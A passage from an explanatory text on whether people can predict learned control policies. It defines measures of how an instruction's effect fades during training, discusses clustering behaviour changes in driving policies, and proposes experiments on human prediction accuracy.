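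δ<sub>*t*</sub> = 1 − *D*<sub>*t*</sub>/*D*<sub>0</sub>

ι<sub>*t*</sub> = (*u*<sub>*t*</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>) / (*g*<sub>0</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>)

*L*<sub>*t*</sub> = δ<sub>*t*</sub> − ι<sub>*t*</sub>

The first quantity, δ, measures how much of the instruction's effect has disappeared. The second, ι, measures how much the model has adopted the strategy without being told to, and the third, *L*, is the loss that this adoption doesn't explain. Suppose that before training, 10 percent of uninstructed answers and 60 percent of instructed answers are in the region. If both shares are 60 percent after training and the answers are otherwise alike, the instruction has no effect because the model now uses the strategy anyway, so δ and ι are both 1 and *L* is 0. If both shares are 10 percent, the instruction has stopped working, and *L* is 1. Cui and colleagues observed both kinds of change during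 ordinary training.

A car with a "comfort" setting could change in the same two ways. After an update, the setting might make no difference, either because the car now always drives gently or because the network no longer responds to the setting. A driver who had left it on would notice nothing in the first case but would get a rougher ride in the second.

For a policy without such settings, an analyst can use the simpler half of the method: start both versions in the same simulated situations, describe their behaviour with one frozen encoder, and list the situations where the behaviour has moved to another cluster. In the example, these would be the cut-ins that leave 15 to 25 metres, and the manufacturer could tell drivers about them in a sentence. A wholly new behaviour would not fit the old clusters, so the analyst would have to look separately for recordings that fit none of them well.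 The number of listed situations can also be small even when the change is important, since cut-ins may be a tiny share of all driving.

### What the replies imply about human accuracy

The replies to the sceptic are claims about machines, but each has a consequence for how well people should be able to predict them:

| Where the modes are | What should follow for people | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
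| Patterns of future behaviour | Knowing a few suitable modes is enough to predict the events that matter | Rules that reveal an agent's strategy helped in Zhang and colleagues' study |
| Activation regions | A larger network is harder to predict, even if it drives in the same way | No experiment above varied the network's size |
| Clusters | People who learn the clusters do better than people who watch the same recordings unsorted | Videos from similar moments helped most in Towers and colleagues' study, which used no clusters |
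| Operating regimes | Prediction is easy within a regime and hard near a switch | Accuracy varied by situation in Anderson and colleagues' study, which did not look for regimes |
| Modes built into the controller | A mode display helps when it is right and misleads when it is wrong | Zhang and colleagues' students could not spot false explanations |

None of this evidence tests a prediction directly. The prediction about activation regions looks the least plausible and would be easy to check, because networks of different sizes can produce nearly the same gait. An experimenter could show people two robots with nearly the same gait but networks of different sizes, and see whether the one with the larger network surprises them more often.

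*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is optimistic about clusters, arguing that people need to understand only the measure of similarity and the model that summarises the policy. Even that may be difficult. Dynamic time warping, for instance, can ignore how late a car brakes, which a pedestrian would not ignore. If people judge similarity differently from the algorithm, they could learn every cluster's name and still place new situations in the wrong clusters.

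Operating regimes allow a more specific test. If a robot's gait shows hysteresis, people who know only its current speed should predict the gait badly between the two switching speeds, while people who also know whether the robot has been speeding up or slowing down should predict it well. Without hysteresis, the extra information should not improve predictions.

The sceptic expects that a list of a trained network's modes will not help people beyond what they learn by watching it. An experimenter could test this by showing three groups the same recordings of a learned driving policy. The first group would also get the list of modes that an algorithm had found. The second would get a list of the same length with boundaries drawn at random, as a control like the instructions without a strategy that Cui and colleagues used. The third would get no list. All three would then predict braking and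 lane changes in new situations, including some near the boundaries. If the real list helped no more than the random one, the modes would be of little use to an operator, even if the algorithm had separated them cleanly.
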